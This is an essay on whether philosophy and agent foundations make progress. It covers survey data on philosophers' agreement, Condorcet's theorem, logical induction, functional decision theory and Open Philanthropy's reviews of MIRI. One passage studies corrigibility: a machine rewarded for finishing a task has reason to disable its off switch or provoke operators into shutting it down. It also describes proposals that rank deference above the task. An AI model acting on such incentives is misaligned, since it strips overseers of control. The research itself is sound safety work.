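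To measure agreement at one time, Chalmers suggests a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

Two people who each chose between two answers by tossing a coin would disagree half the time. In a large field split 80 to 20, two members picked at random disagree 32 per cent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.32/0.5 = 0.36. A 60 to 40 split gives an alpha of only 0.04, hardly more agreement than coin tosses would produce.

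Chalmers's main evidence is a survey that he and David Bourget ran in 2009 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy. They sent thirty questions to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, mostly in the English-speaking tradition, and 47 per cent replied. On 23 of the questions, fewer than 60 per cent accepted or leaned toward the leading view. Only one view had more than 80 per cent support: that there is an external world and we need not be sceptical about it. Atheism, scientific realism and the view that some knowledge does not depend on experience each had between 71 and 75 per cent support.

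One of the thirty questions, Newcomb's problem, also interests researchers in agent foundations. A very reliable predictor has set out two boxes. The open one contains 1,000 dollars. The closed one contains a million dollars if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes gets you 1,000 dollars more than taking only the closed one, whatever it contains. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave richer. In 2009, 31 per cent of the philosophers favoured taking both boxes, 21 per cent favoured taking one, and 47 per cent gave some other answer, such as that they did not know the problem. When Bourget and Chalmers repeated the survey in 2020, 39 per cent favoured both boxes and 31 per cent favoured one. The two sides agree on the arithmetic but disagree about what makes a choice rational,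 which is a conceptual problem.

The 2020 survey found little change elsewhere. Julia Smith (2024), in *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress*, quotes 79 per cent support for the external world, down from 82, and 72 per cent for knowledge independent of experience, up from 71. Dellsén and colleagues found that, among philosophers who answered both surveys, the leading view that gained the most support was that a person's identity over time depends on psychological connections. It rose 2.1 percentage points, from 35.6 to 37.7. But the surveys were eleven years apart, which is a short period for questions that are centuries old.

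Chalmers also compares the two fields over a longer period, starting with the 23 problems that David Hilbert set mathematicians in 1900. Mathematicians have clearly solved about ten and partly solved another seven. Philosophers have not reached universal agreement on any of the questions in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912). The comparison favours mathematics somewhat, since most of Hilbert's questions were precise enough for a proof to answer.

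Two of Hilbert's problems show how much agreement about whether a problem is solved can depend on a concept. The tenth was to find a procedure that determines whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no Turing machine can do this. Mathematicians count the problem as solved because they already agreed that Turing had captured what a procedure is. Without that agreement, the proof would have left open whether some other kind of procedure could do it. Hilbert's first problem was to determine whether any infinite size lies between that of the whole numbers and that of the points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms, if consistent, can neither prove nor refute that one does. Everyone accepts the proofs, but some mathematicians regard the result as the answer,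 while others hope for better axioms.

### Progress without agreement

Chalmers thinks that philosophy does make progress, though less than one might hope. If the views that have gained ground are right, perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more philosophers held true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 in 2009 than in 1809. Individuals and small groups may have reached the truth without persuading everyone else. Philosophers have also converged on many smaller points, most of them negative. For example, nearly all deny that knowledge is simply justified true belief, because in 1963 Edmund Gettier described cases in which a justified belief is true only by luck. Chalmers also accepts that philosophers now understand the big questions much better and have better arguments about them, even where they agree no more than before.

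Defenders of deconfusion usually claim progress of this last kind. Chalmers values such progress, but says that people who turn to clarity because they lack answers are lowering their sights. Keren, in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*, replies that if philosophy has one main goal, it is to understand its problems. Keren imagines brain activity that occurs only when someone is thinking of a true philosophical claim. By scanning for it, philosophers could find out whether there are moral facts and all agree, but they would not understand the answer any better. Mathematicians are in a similar position with the Riemann proof. In the 2020 survey, 46.6 per cent of philosophers said that philosophy makes a little progress and 41.7 per cent said that it makes a lot.

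Other optimists think that surveys conceal past successes. The philosopher Daniel Stoljar distinguishes a topic from the questions asked about it. Coliva and Doulas explain his main example in *Philosophical Progress, Skepticism, and Disagreement*. René Descartes and the contemporary philosopher Frank Jackson both wrote about mind and body, but they asked different questions. Descartes's problem arose because he identified matter with whatever is extended in space. Stoljar thinks that philosophers have agreed to reject this assumption and so have solved Descartes's problem. Because the problem that replaced it has the same name, philosophers seem to have made no progress.

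Coliva and Doulas doubt that philosophers have all converged on this point, and add that if the assumption is false for empirical reasons, philosophy does not deserve the credit. Their objection is reasonable about Descartes, but Stoljar's distinction is useful for judging conceptual work in general. People often stop asking a question after it has been successfully clarified. Nobody lists Galileo's paradox among the open problems of mathematics, so an outsider who asks only about current disputes will never hear of it. Chalmers's method avoids this mistake because it starts from an old list, and MIRI's 2014 agenda could serve as the list for agent foundations.

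According to Dellsén and colleagues, Herman Cappelen thinks that economists agree no more about their big questions than philosophers do, and that the survey of philosophers may not represent the profession. Bryan Frances points to the many questions on which philosophers do agree. Dellsén and colleagues also give examples of disagreement in the sciences. Astrophysicists in a 2019 study reported "some" disagreement about the physics of cosmic rays. Two cognitive scientists wrote in 2012 that their field's failure to settle on one theory of a simple kind of deductive reasoning was "a small disaster". These examples show that disagreement isn't unique to philosophy, but most of them don't bear on Chalmers's claim, because he compared philosophy only with mathematics and the natural sciences.

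A better explanation is that parts of philosophy became separate disciplines once people had developed methods for answering their questions, as happened with physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics. Chalmers accepts that this explains some of the difference. But he points out that psychologists have not settled how the mind is related to the body, and that we would still want to know why the remaining questions are so hard to agree on.

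Chalmers's own explanation begins with a difference in premises. Mathematicians argue from axioms and scientists from observations, which almost everyone in their field accepts. An argument for a major philosophical view nearly always includes a premise that opponents can reject without giving up much. For example, utilitarians hold that we should do whatever produces the most good. Critics object that a surgeon would then have to kill one healthy person to save five patients who need organs. This objection defeats simple versions of utilitarianism, but utilitarians responded by developing more complicated ones. Chalmers says such arguments lead to "sophisticated disagreement".

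Formal methods do not remove the difficulty, because a philosopher who uses a theorem must add a premise connecting it to the original question. That premise is often as controversial as the conclusion. Agent foundations has the same problem whenever researchers apply its theorems about ideal agents to real machines.

### When a majority is probably right

Smith asks whether agreement among the people in a field gives anyone else a reason to believe them. She uses the French mathematician Condorcet's 1785 theorem about a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If the members judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than any one member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

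Take eleven judges who each have a 0.6 chance of being right. The majority is right if at least six of them are, so we add up the probabilities of six, seven and so on up to eleven correct judges:

Σ C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.75, for k from 6 to 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of eleven. With 101 such judges, the majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each judge has only a 0.4 chance of being right, a majority of eleven is right about 25 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 only about 2 per cent. Adding more bad judges makes the verdict worse.

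The judges also have to be independent. If ten of the eleven copy the other one, their unanimous verdict is right only as often as that one judge, or 60 per cent of the time. Weaker influence lowers accuracy less. Suppose the eleven split into groups of four, four and three, and each group follows a leader who judges independently. The majority is then right 65 per cent of the time, the same as a panel of three. David Estlund showed in 1994 that opinion leaders generally affect a group's accuracy as if the group were smaller.

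Smith thinks philosophers are probably independent enough, since they weigh arguments for themselves and journals want original work. This seems too generous. In 1951 W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between statements that are true because of what they mean and those that are true because of how the world is. Chalmers thinks the distinction was unpopular for decades partly because of Quine's standing and his influence on graduate students. Smith herself repeats G. A. Cohen's observation that most of his generation at Oxford believed in the distinction, while most of those who studied at Harvard, where Quine taught, did not. In 2009, 65 per cent of the philosophers surveyed accepted the distinction or leaned toward accepting it.

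Smith's main objection concerns competence. In the theorem, competence means only the chance of giving the right answer, so a brilliant philosopher can have very little of it. Members can differ in competence, but their average must be above one half. Smith doubts that we can assume this, because of myside bias, the tendency to look for and judge evidence in a way that favours what one already believes. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Each side found the study that supported its own opinion more convincing. Later researchers found that intelligent people are just as prone to this bias, and some evidence suggests that they are better at defending what they already think.

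If philosophers reason like this, their chance of being right depends heavily on where they started. Suppose people keep their original view four times out of five, whatever it was, and otherwise switch to the other one. If each person has a two-thirds chance of starting with the right view, the average competence is

(2/3 × 0.8) + (1/3 × 0.2) = 0.6,

but if the chance is only one third, the average is 0.4. A majority of eleven would be right 75 per cent of the time in the first case and 25 per cent in the second. If we consider the two cases equally likely, the majority has an even chance of being right and tells us nothing. To find out which case we are in, we would have to know which starting view was correct, and then we would not need to ask the majority.

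Smith allows for exceptions. Most people believe in the external world before they study philosophy, and if they are right, the bias does no harm. The bias should also matter less for narrow or abstract questions, such as those about the rules of modal logic, because few people arrive with convictions about them. But students can become attached to a view early in their training, as Cohen's example suggests, and convictions about one question can affect how people reason about another. Smith concludes that for many philosophical questions, agreement does not give even a weak reason to believe the agreed answer, and that in practice it is hard to tell which questions are exceptions.

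Her conclusion depends on how strong the bias is and on whether good arguments can overcome it. Suppose that people who start with the wrong view switch 40 per cent of the time, and those who start with the right one only 10 per cent. Even if only a third start out right, the average competence is (1/3 × 0.9) + (2/3 × 0.4), or about 0.57. Smith shows that we cannot assume philosophical arguments have this effect, but not that they are too weak to have it. This suggests collecting evidence on how many people changed their minds and in which direction, which surveys of current opinion leave out.

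### Whether mathematical fields escape

Smith thinks scientists are no less biased than philosophers, but that their disciplines limit the damage because scientists agree more about what counts as evidence and can keep collecting data. For example, chemists who believed in phlogiston revised their theory to fit new measurements, but after Antoine Lavoisier's experiments in the 1770s the revisions became too strained, and by the early 1800s chemists had abandoned the theory.

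Mathematicians can't usually settle a question by collecting data, but they agree about what counts as evidence. In *Are Philosophers Absurd?*, a 2026 draft, Lewis Ross observes that logicians and social choice theorists, who study collective decisions, often agree on what makes a proof satisfactory even when they disagree about much else. Anyone who disputes a theorem has to find a gap in its proof, as Heawood did with Kempe's. Smith's argument therefore gives little reason to distrust mathematicians who have checked a proof and agree that it is valid.

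Mathematicians have no procedure for choosing definitions that is comparable to checking a proof, so people who accept all the same theorems can still define randomness or chaos differently. Smith remarks that philosophical arguments often depend on definitions and value judgements, which are easier to deny than observations. Mathematical fields that are meant to describe the world also depend on such premises. If researchers in agent foundations agree that a theorem follows from a definition, and enough competent people have checked the proof, we can trust them about as much as other mathematicians. If they agree that the definition captures what an agent is, we should trust that agreement about as much as agreement among philosophers.

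This second kind of agreement can be better founded, as it was in computability. Undisputed test cases and Turing's explicit assumptions constrained logicians' judgments, though less than measurements constrained chemists'. Smith's doubts apply in full to fields without such checks.

### Progress that divides a field

Disagreement is not a reliable sign of failure either. Dellsén and colleagues consider the idea that a field has answered a question only when a large share of its experts, perhaps 80 per cent, accept an answer. A rise in support for the right answer from 75 to 85 per cent would then be progress, but a rise from 65 to 75 would not, which seems arbitrary.

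They describe two accounts of progress that don't require a threshold. The first averages how close each expert's answer is to the truth. If all the experts accept a mistaken theory and half of them then adopt a better one, the average improves even though the experts go from unanimous to evenly split. On the second account, a field progresses when someone publishes information that enables people to understand the subject better. A correct theory in a journal could therefore count as progress even if it persuaded none of the experts.

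Logicians were in roughly this position in 1935, when Church's proposal had not yet convinced Gödel. Two leading experts disagreed, but logic was better off than before the proposal.

However, nobody could have been sure of this at the time, because calculating the average closeness to the truth requires knowing which theory is closer, and the experts disagreed about that. Dellsén and colleagues accept that disagreement makes it harder to tell which changes are progress, and suggest that science and philosophy may differ more in how easily we can recognize progress than in whether they make it. They add that long disputes use up effort that could have gone into other questions, although disagreement can also protect a field from confirmation bias. Critics therefore can't infer from the divisions in agent foundations that the field has failed, but defenders who say it is progressing despite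 those divisions need separate evidence.

Ross looks for progress within smaller groups. Scholars of law and economics, for example, share assumptions about what laws are for and how to assess them, so they can rely on one another's results and divide up the work, as scientists do. Ross thinks that such a group may know the answer to a big question while the rest of the discipline disagrees. He compares its members to pupils who learn science at one school while the school across the road teaches creationism. Those pupils know the science even though they were lucky to attend the school that taught it.

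This gives members of a group a reason to trust one another, but it doesn't help an outsider choose between groups. Ross admits that any given philosopher is rather unlikely to be in the right camp. He also says that if a group seems too divided to count as one research programme, we should draw its boundaries more tightly. That doesn't weaken his argument, but it means anyone can find near-unanimity by choosing a small enough group.

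Lasting agreement may even be a bad sign. In *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, Helton (2022) imagines one large community of philosophers that agrees on nearly all the fundamental questions for as long as it exists, and another that never settles any of them. To her, something seems wrong with the first, perhaps a kind of dogmatism, while the second might be flourishing. She argues that either such agreement indicates a defect or our present philosophical methods are too poor to produce knowledge. She acknowledges that some philosophers do not share her intuition, and hardly anyone would have it about mathematics. Mathematicians all agree that there are infinitely many primes, but nobody calls this dogmatic, because outsiders can check the proof. It is more reasonable to be suspicious of agreement on claims that outsiders cannot check.

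### What makes agreement informative

Agreement is stronger evidence when people reached the same conclusion independently. Suppose a researcher has a 10 per cent chance of finding the right definition of a concept and a 1 per cent chance of choosing each of 90 wrong ones. If two researchers independently propose the same definition, it has a 53 per cent chance of being right. With three researchers the chance is 92 per cent, because they would rarely make the same mistake. But if they have all read the same books, and those books make one wrong definition as tempting as the right one, the chance that they are right never rises above one half, however many agree. This is the systematic error that Kreisel worried about. The strength of the evidence therefore depends partly on what the people who agree had read and who had taught them. Post's agreement with Turing was better evidence than Kleene's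 agreement with Church, who was his teacher.

A converted opponent is better evidence for a framework than a new recruit. A sympathetic reader might accept a framework 90 per cent of the time if it were right and 80 per cent if it were wrong, so this reader's approval multiplies the odds that it is right by only about 1.1. A committed opponent might accept it 10 per cent of the time if it were right and 2 per cent if it were wrong, so this person's approval multiplies the odds by five. These numbers are invented, but research on myside bias supports the general pattern. Smith uses the bias to explain why so few philosophers abandon views they are strongly committed to. Frank Jackson is an exception, since he rejected his own famous argument against physicalism, the view that everything is physical. If such conversions are rare, each one is stronger evidence. The best example is Gödel, whom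 Turing's paper won over. A fair count must also include people who once believed in the framework and gave it up, since supporters are more likely to mention the converts they gained.

Outsiders can help if they have the skill to follow the work and nothing to gain from its success. A mathematician who confirms a proof has not endorsed the definitions in it, so anyone who commissions a review, as people have done for some of MIRI's papers, should ask about both. The most useful outsiders are people who need the concept for their own work, because a bad definition will waste their time.

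Finally, we need to know why people entered the field. In the 2009 survey, 73 per cent of all the philosophers accepted or leaned toward atheism, but about 72 per cent of the specialists in philosophy of religion accepted or leaned toward theism. The specialists may know arguments that the others have missed, but people who already believe in God are also more likely to choose the subject. To learn how much each explanation contributes, someone would have to ask the specialists what they believed before they began.

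Self-selection can be even stronger in a small field that people join because its approach appeals to them. Suppose 1,000 capable people read about a new framework, 50 find it convincing and go to work on it, and the other 950 return to what they were doing. A survey of the field would find that everyone agrees, although 95 per cent of those who looked at the framework turned it down. Some of the 950 will have left for reasons unrelated to its merits, such as a lack of jobs, so somebody has to ask them why. Chalmers's measure would not reveal this, because convergence rises whenever a doubter leaves.

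## What agent foundations has cleared up so far

Much of the research in agent foundations since MIRI's 2014 agenda concerns four puzzles.

One puzzle is how an agent can reason about a world that it is part of. In the standard theory of ideal learning, a learner considers every world that a computer program could simulate. But no program could carry out the learner's calculations, so none of those worlds contains the learner. Another puzzle is how to be uncertain about mathematical facts, which a reasoner could work out given enough time. Researchers also want to know how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, and how to build an agent that lets people correct it.

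### Prices for unproved statements

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for doubt about a calculation. If it is true that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that claim follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A claim is always at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfectly consistent reasoner would have to be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues trace this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. As with Hilbert's decision problem, people had stated the difficulty long before anyone had a definition that dealt with it.

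"Logical Induction" treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents means a probability of 75 per cent. Each day a slow theorem prover may add to its list of proved statements, and the reasoner posts new prices. Traders, which are computer programs, then buy and sell. The time each trader takes to work out its strategy can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

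We value a trader's shares under every assignment of true or false to statements that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with what the prover has proved so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable series of prices that no trader can exploit.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day ten, the trader has risked at most five dollars and gains 50 cents a day from then on, without limit, so these prices fail the test. A trader can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove. If the prover shows that A or B is true, without settling which, ten shares of each, at 20 cents for A and 30 cents for B, cost five dollars and are together worth at least ten. *Betting on what is neither verifiable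 nor falsifiable* (2024), which calls this framework the "crown jewel" of its literature, explains that a market that paid out only on proof would be pricing provability rather than truth.

The main theorem is that for any such prover, some algorithm computes prices that meet the criterion. This is hard to prove because the prices depend on the trades and the trades depend on the prices. For example, the statement "my price today is below 50 cents" is true at 40 cents, so buyers profit, and false at 60 cents, so sellers profit. If traders switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would work. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices, so a trader that buys at one price and sells at another does neither at some price in between.

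The logical induction algorithm combines all the traders into one. It makes copies of the kth trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and divides the trades of the copy with b dollars by 2^(k + b). The combined trader can never lose more than $2, but if any single trader could profit without limit, so could the combined one. Each day the algorithm finds prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing, and these possible gains shrink fast enough that their sum is finite.

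Many properties follow from the criterion by similar arguments. If the price of a statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must settle. The settled prices obey the laws of probability. A logical inductor also learns patterns before the prover can confirm them. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but nobody can prove this in general. The prover can confirm it for the nth input only by running the program, which may take far longer than n days. But the day-n price of the statement about the nth input still approaches a dollar as n grows, because otherwise a trader could keep buying these statements too cheaply. Similarly, if no trader can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" approaches ten cents.

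Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from such a reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit in practice, and proved that ten more follow. Deriving ten properties from two is fruitfulness in Carnap's sense. Without the proof, nobody would know whether one computable method could have all twelve. Another of the seventeen is that confidence in a general law should approach certainty as confirmed instances accumulate, but no method can combine this with two of the twelve.

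The algorithm is useless in practice, as its inventors say. It is extremely slow, and nobody can calculate how long to wait before trusting a price. Suppose a program could name, for any provable statement, a day after which its price stays above any level we choose short of a dollar. We could then test whether any statement is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a price at or below one of these levels after the day named for it. One search would always succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement never approaches a dollar. But Church and Turing showed that no program can decide provability for every statement.

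Changing the prices on any finite number of days also doesn't affect whether the criterion holds. A reasoner could set nonsensical prices for the first billion days and still be a logical inductor, so no finite record can show that a system is not one.

The definition also isn't unique in the way Gödel thought Turing's was. Garrabrant and colleagues could have allowed faster or slower traders, and two logical inductors can disagree forever about a statement that the prover never settles. The criterion is more like the definitions of randomness, each of which depends on a choice of tests. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, calls it a "partial solution", which seems right.

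### Choosing when others can predict you

Philosophers are still divided on Newcomb's problem. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because it ranks acts by what they would cause. Evidential decision theory recommends taking one, because it ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that you had done them. But evidential decision theory does badly on the smoking lesion problem, in which smoking is harmless and a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. In its simple form, the theory recommends that people not smoke, because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, even though abstaining wouldn't lower their risk of cancer.

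In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose a rule under which an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. The agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, given that everything carrying out the same procedure will produce the same output. In their analogy, two working calculators on opposite sides of the world give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Similarly, a predictor with a good model of the agent will reach the same decision as the agent. The lesion doesn't carry out the agent's decision procedure, so deciding to smoke has no effect on whether the agent has the lesion.

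If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box is worth 990,000 dollars on average and taking both is worth 11,000. Two identical reasoners in separate rooms who follow the same rule will cooperate, and each gets a million dollars. If they follow causal decision theory, both defect, because defecting brings each an extra 1,000 dollars whatever the other does, and they end up with only 1,000 each.

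Defenders of causal theory reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, and that one could also invent a predictor who rewards anyone who always picks the first option in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor cares only about which boxes people take, not how they decide. They also point out that a follower of causal theory would sign a contract, before the prediction, to take only one box, but would refuse a contract never to smoke. Newcomb's problem and the smoking problem must therefore differ in some way that matters, even by the standards of causal theory, and this clarifies the debate whichever theory is right.

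The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a journal that rejected it, published his criticisms in 2018. In one of his examples, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. His father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the right choice under the theory were to have no children, the man would probably not exist. Under the theory, he should therefore have children, even though he already exists whatever he does.

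The philosopher William MacAskill gave a starker example in 2019. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs 100 dollars. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will kill you if you take it. A predictor put the bomb there because she expected you to take the right-hand box. She errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, and would have left the left-hand box empty if she had expected you to take it. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left-hand box despite the bomb. The theory's defenders accept this, because people who would make that choice almost never find a bomb, and so almost always save 100 dollars.

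The two sides disagree about whether to judge a choice by its results for someone who can already see the bomb, or to judge a rule by its average results for everyone who might face the problem. No theorem settles this, and each side can keep its premise by accepting the odd consequences, so it is an example of what Chalmers calls sophisticated disagreement.

MacAskill's objection about vagueness is more serious. A predictor might simulate you in detail, use a short questionnaire, or just know how people from your town usually choose. The theory treats a detailed simulation like the second calculator and a statistical pattern like the lesion, but it has no rule for where one becomes the other. Two careful readers could therefore disagree about which choice it implies in the questionnaire case. The theory also requires an agent to consider what would happen if a fixed mathematical function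 gave an output it does not give. Garrabrant and colleagues list reasoning about such impossible situations among their open problems.

Functional decision theory has had some success with philosophers. In 2020 *The Journal of Philosophy* published a defence of it by Soares and Benjamin Levinstein. A narrower result about prediction is better established. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A theorem proved by Martin Löb in 1955 implies that both find the proof and cooperate, even though the setup looks circular. In 2016 Andrew Critch, then at MIRI, proved a version for programs that can search only for proofs up to a certain length.

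### Testing by counterexample

Mark Xu, an alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that theoretical research is more like experimental work than people think. He was studying how to get an AI system to report what it knows. He recommends working out exactly what an algorithm should do in a few simple cases, writing down a general algorithm that does it, and then looking for a case where it fails. He says finding a failure is usually the easiest part, because by then both the goal and the algorithm are precise.

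This partly answers the worry that the person who runs a thought experiment also decides how it comes out. Once the requirement and the proposal are in writing, anyone can look for a counterexample. But a counterexample works only if people agree about what should happen in the test case. Defenders of functional decision theory did not accept MacAskill's bomb case as a refutation, because they thought taking the bomb was correct.

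People agree more about an agent that accepts correction. Suppose a machine gets 10 points for completing a task and none if its operators switch it off first. It has a reason to disable the switch. If the operators give it 20 points for being switched off, it has a reason to provoke them into switching it off. If they give it exactly as many points as it would expect from carrying on, it has no reason to keep the switch working. In 2015 Soares and three colleagues examined proposals of this kind and found none that met all their requirements. Their work left the problem unsolved, but it showed why rewarding a machine for obeying, a solution many competent engineers might have suggested, is not enough.

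In 2025 the computer scientist Aran Nayebi proposed strictly ranking a machine's goals, with deferring to people and keeping the off switch usable placed above the task, so that no amount of success at the task could make up for disobedience. He proved limits on how often such a machine would misbehave if it had learned these goals with small errors. The guarantee is only as good as the formal definitions of deference and the other goals, but critics can now challenge those definitions with counterexamples.

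### Theorems that answer other people's questions

Some of the field's results solve problems that outsiders posed. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game can learn to predict one another if each starts by giving some probability to what the others will actually do. Finding a wide range of strategies that meets this condition was hard, because the other players are learners too, and a learner that considers many strategies is usually more complicated than any strategy it considers.

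Researchers at MIRI and their colleagues dealt with this by imagining a device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. If a program queries the device about what it will do and then does the opposite, the device answers at random. In 2025 Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor used this idea to construct a class of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best replies of players who consider the whole class. They showed that computers can approximate the construction as closely as we like. This is progress on the puzzle of an agent that is part of its world, at least where the rest of the world consists of similar agents.

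Also in 2025, Jonathan Richens and three colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed a dispute among AI researchers about whether a capable agent needs an internal model of its environment. Suppose a robot will press a lever 100 times and can choose one of two goals, either that a light comes on at most r times or that it comes on more than r times. A competent robot chooses the likelier goal. If its choice changes when r is about 30, the light must come on after roughly 30 per cent of presses. We can therefore work out this probability from the robot's choices, so the robot must in some sense contain it. Richens and his colleagues proved that the same holds for any agent that does well enough at a wide range of goals with many steps. Their proof assumes that the agent can see the complete state of its world, which no agent inside a large world can do.

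### What reviewers thought

Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, tried to assess agent foundations in 2016, when MIRI did most of the research. It asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous eighteen months. Four technical advisers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student reviewed the results, and a programme officer spent about 100 hours studying the agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

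Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The advisers' discussion suggested that an intelligent graduate student might produce about as much as the five results together in one to three years without supervision. There was strong consensus that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years. That now looks more likely, since the leading AI systems of 2026 rely on deep learning. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI 500,000 dollars, after considering 1.5 million a year for two years.

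The best-received paper in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) was about software that checks proofs about new versions of itself. An outside expert estimated that only about twenty people in the world had the background to begin such a project, but noted that the paper did not try its method on any real example of self-updating software. One of the funder's advisers was impressed by the logic but doubted that the problem would arise, because real AI systems would probably reason by rules of thumb.

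In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI*, Soares (2016) replied that rules of thumb probably won't work well if they approximate something that wouldn't work. This is a fair point about rules that approximate an ideal, but nobody had shown that an AI system's rules would approximate the kind of reasoner MIRI was studying. A reviewer of another paper asked for natural examples where its algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not, and Soares agreed that the lack of them was a weakness.

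MIRI had predicted that, without much more time for discussion, the reviewers would probably not be impressed whether or not it had made progress. If that was true, their poor opinion is weak evidence against the work, but outsiders also had no practical way to tell whether MIRI had made progress. In *Is the logical induction result going to be published/presented at a conference?*, an online discussion, someone from MIRI objects that the funder left out the only paper MIRI had written with publication and academic readers in mind. That paper was an early version of the work on Kalai and Lehrer's problem.

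Logical induction was among the five results, but MIRI had not yet written it up and asked the funder to keep it confidential. Only two people reviewed it, both close to Open Philanthropy. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) listed a very positive review of logical induction as the first reason for renewing and increasing the grant sooner than planned. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the reviewer was a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom at least one of the funder's close advisers considered outstanding. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records the new grant as $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy later added about $2.65 million over two years.

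This change of mind is some evidence in the agenda's favour, since the funder had begun with strong reservations. But one favourable review of one result is hardly enough to vindicate the agenda, and it was still unclear whether the theory would be useful for real systems.

### Why MIRI moved on

MIRI began full-time technical research in 2013 and added a second agenda, closer to machine learning, in 2016. The new directions that Soares announced in 2018 were mostly secret, and at the end of 2020 MIRI said that they had largely failed. In January 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and that it would put policy and public communication first. It parted with its agent foundations team later that year. Its main reason was the shortage of time, so the decision is weak evidence about whether the theory was improving, though it does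 count against the hope that the theory would be ready when AI developers needed it.

### Whether everyone is confused about agency

People in the field often justify their work by saying "we are confused about agency". A post with that title, by someone deeply involved in this research, argues that the phrase has become a way to signal membership in the field. Statistics, economics, game theory and computer science already share a large body of theory about agents, and the writer thinks it very likely covers most of the necessary concepts. The writer thinks there is about a 65 per cent chance that "confused" is the wrong description.

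The post compares agency to life. Biologists have general principles, such as evolution by natural selection, but living things use many mechanisms, and no short definition covers them all. If agency is like this, researchers should work on particular confusions that matter for safety, such as what it means for one system to let another correct it.

A commenter replies that the slogan is about anomalies in the current paradigm, in which agents maximise expected utility (the average value of possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). The commenter thinks these anomalies suggest that a better paradigm exists, and notes that physicists before Einstein could also have said they had many good equations involving space and time. The writer answers that nothing guarantees an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power, and that the search for one might never end. Another commenter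 argues that any such theory should agree with the existing one as the limits on computing power are removed.

Logical induction partly supports both sides. It began with an anomaly in the existing theory, and its prices obey the ordinary laws of probability in the limit, as the second commenter would expect. But Garrabrant and colleagues solved one specific problem with mostly familiar tools, and left open how a reasoner should decide what to think about. One such success doesn't show that a unified theory exists.

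The comparison with life may also support the critics more than the writer intended. Another commenter points out that biologists before Darwin had plenty of knowledge too, and that even those of 1900 did not know how genes regulate one another. They could not have listed the concepts they lacked. But the same is true of every science at every time, so it cannot show that agency needs new foundations more than other subjects do.

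When Altair said in his dialogue with Van Nostrand that the field was not yet reducing anyone's confusion, he was judging it by a demanding standard. He told her that he already has an informal concept in mind, as mathematicians had an informal concept of an effective method, and is trying to characterise it formally. None of these results does that. Garrabrant and colleagues define a good reasoner about logic, which need not choose any actions, and Richens and colleagues assume an agent that is already competent. But he overlooked that someone who once thought consistent reasoners must know every digit of π can now see which assumption to give up.

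## Whether agent foundations can be tested on existing systems

In August 2025 Altair explained in *Agent foundations* why he runs no experiments. The agents he wants to understand are far more powerful than anything that exists, and he thinks building one to experiment on would be too dangerous. He adds that existing AI models are no substitute because they do not display the phenomenon he is trying to understand.

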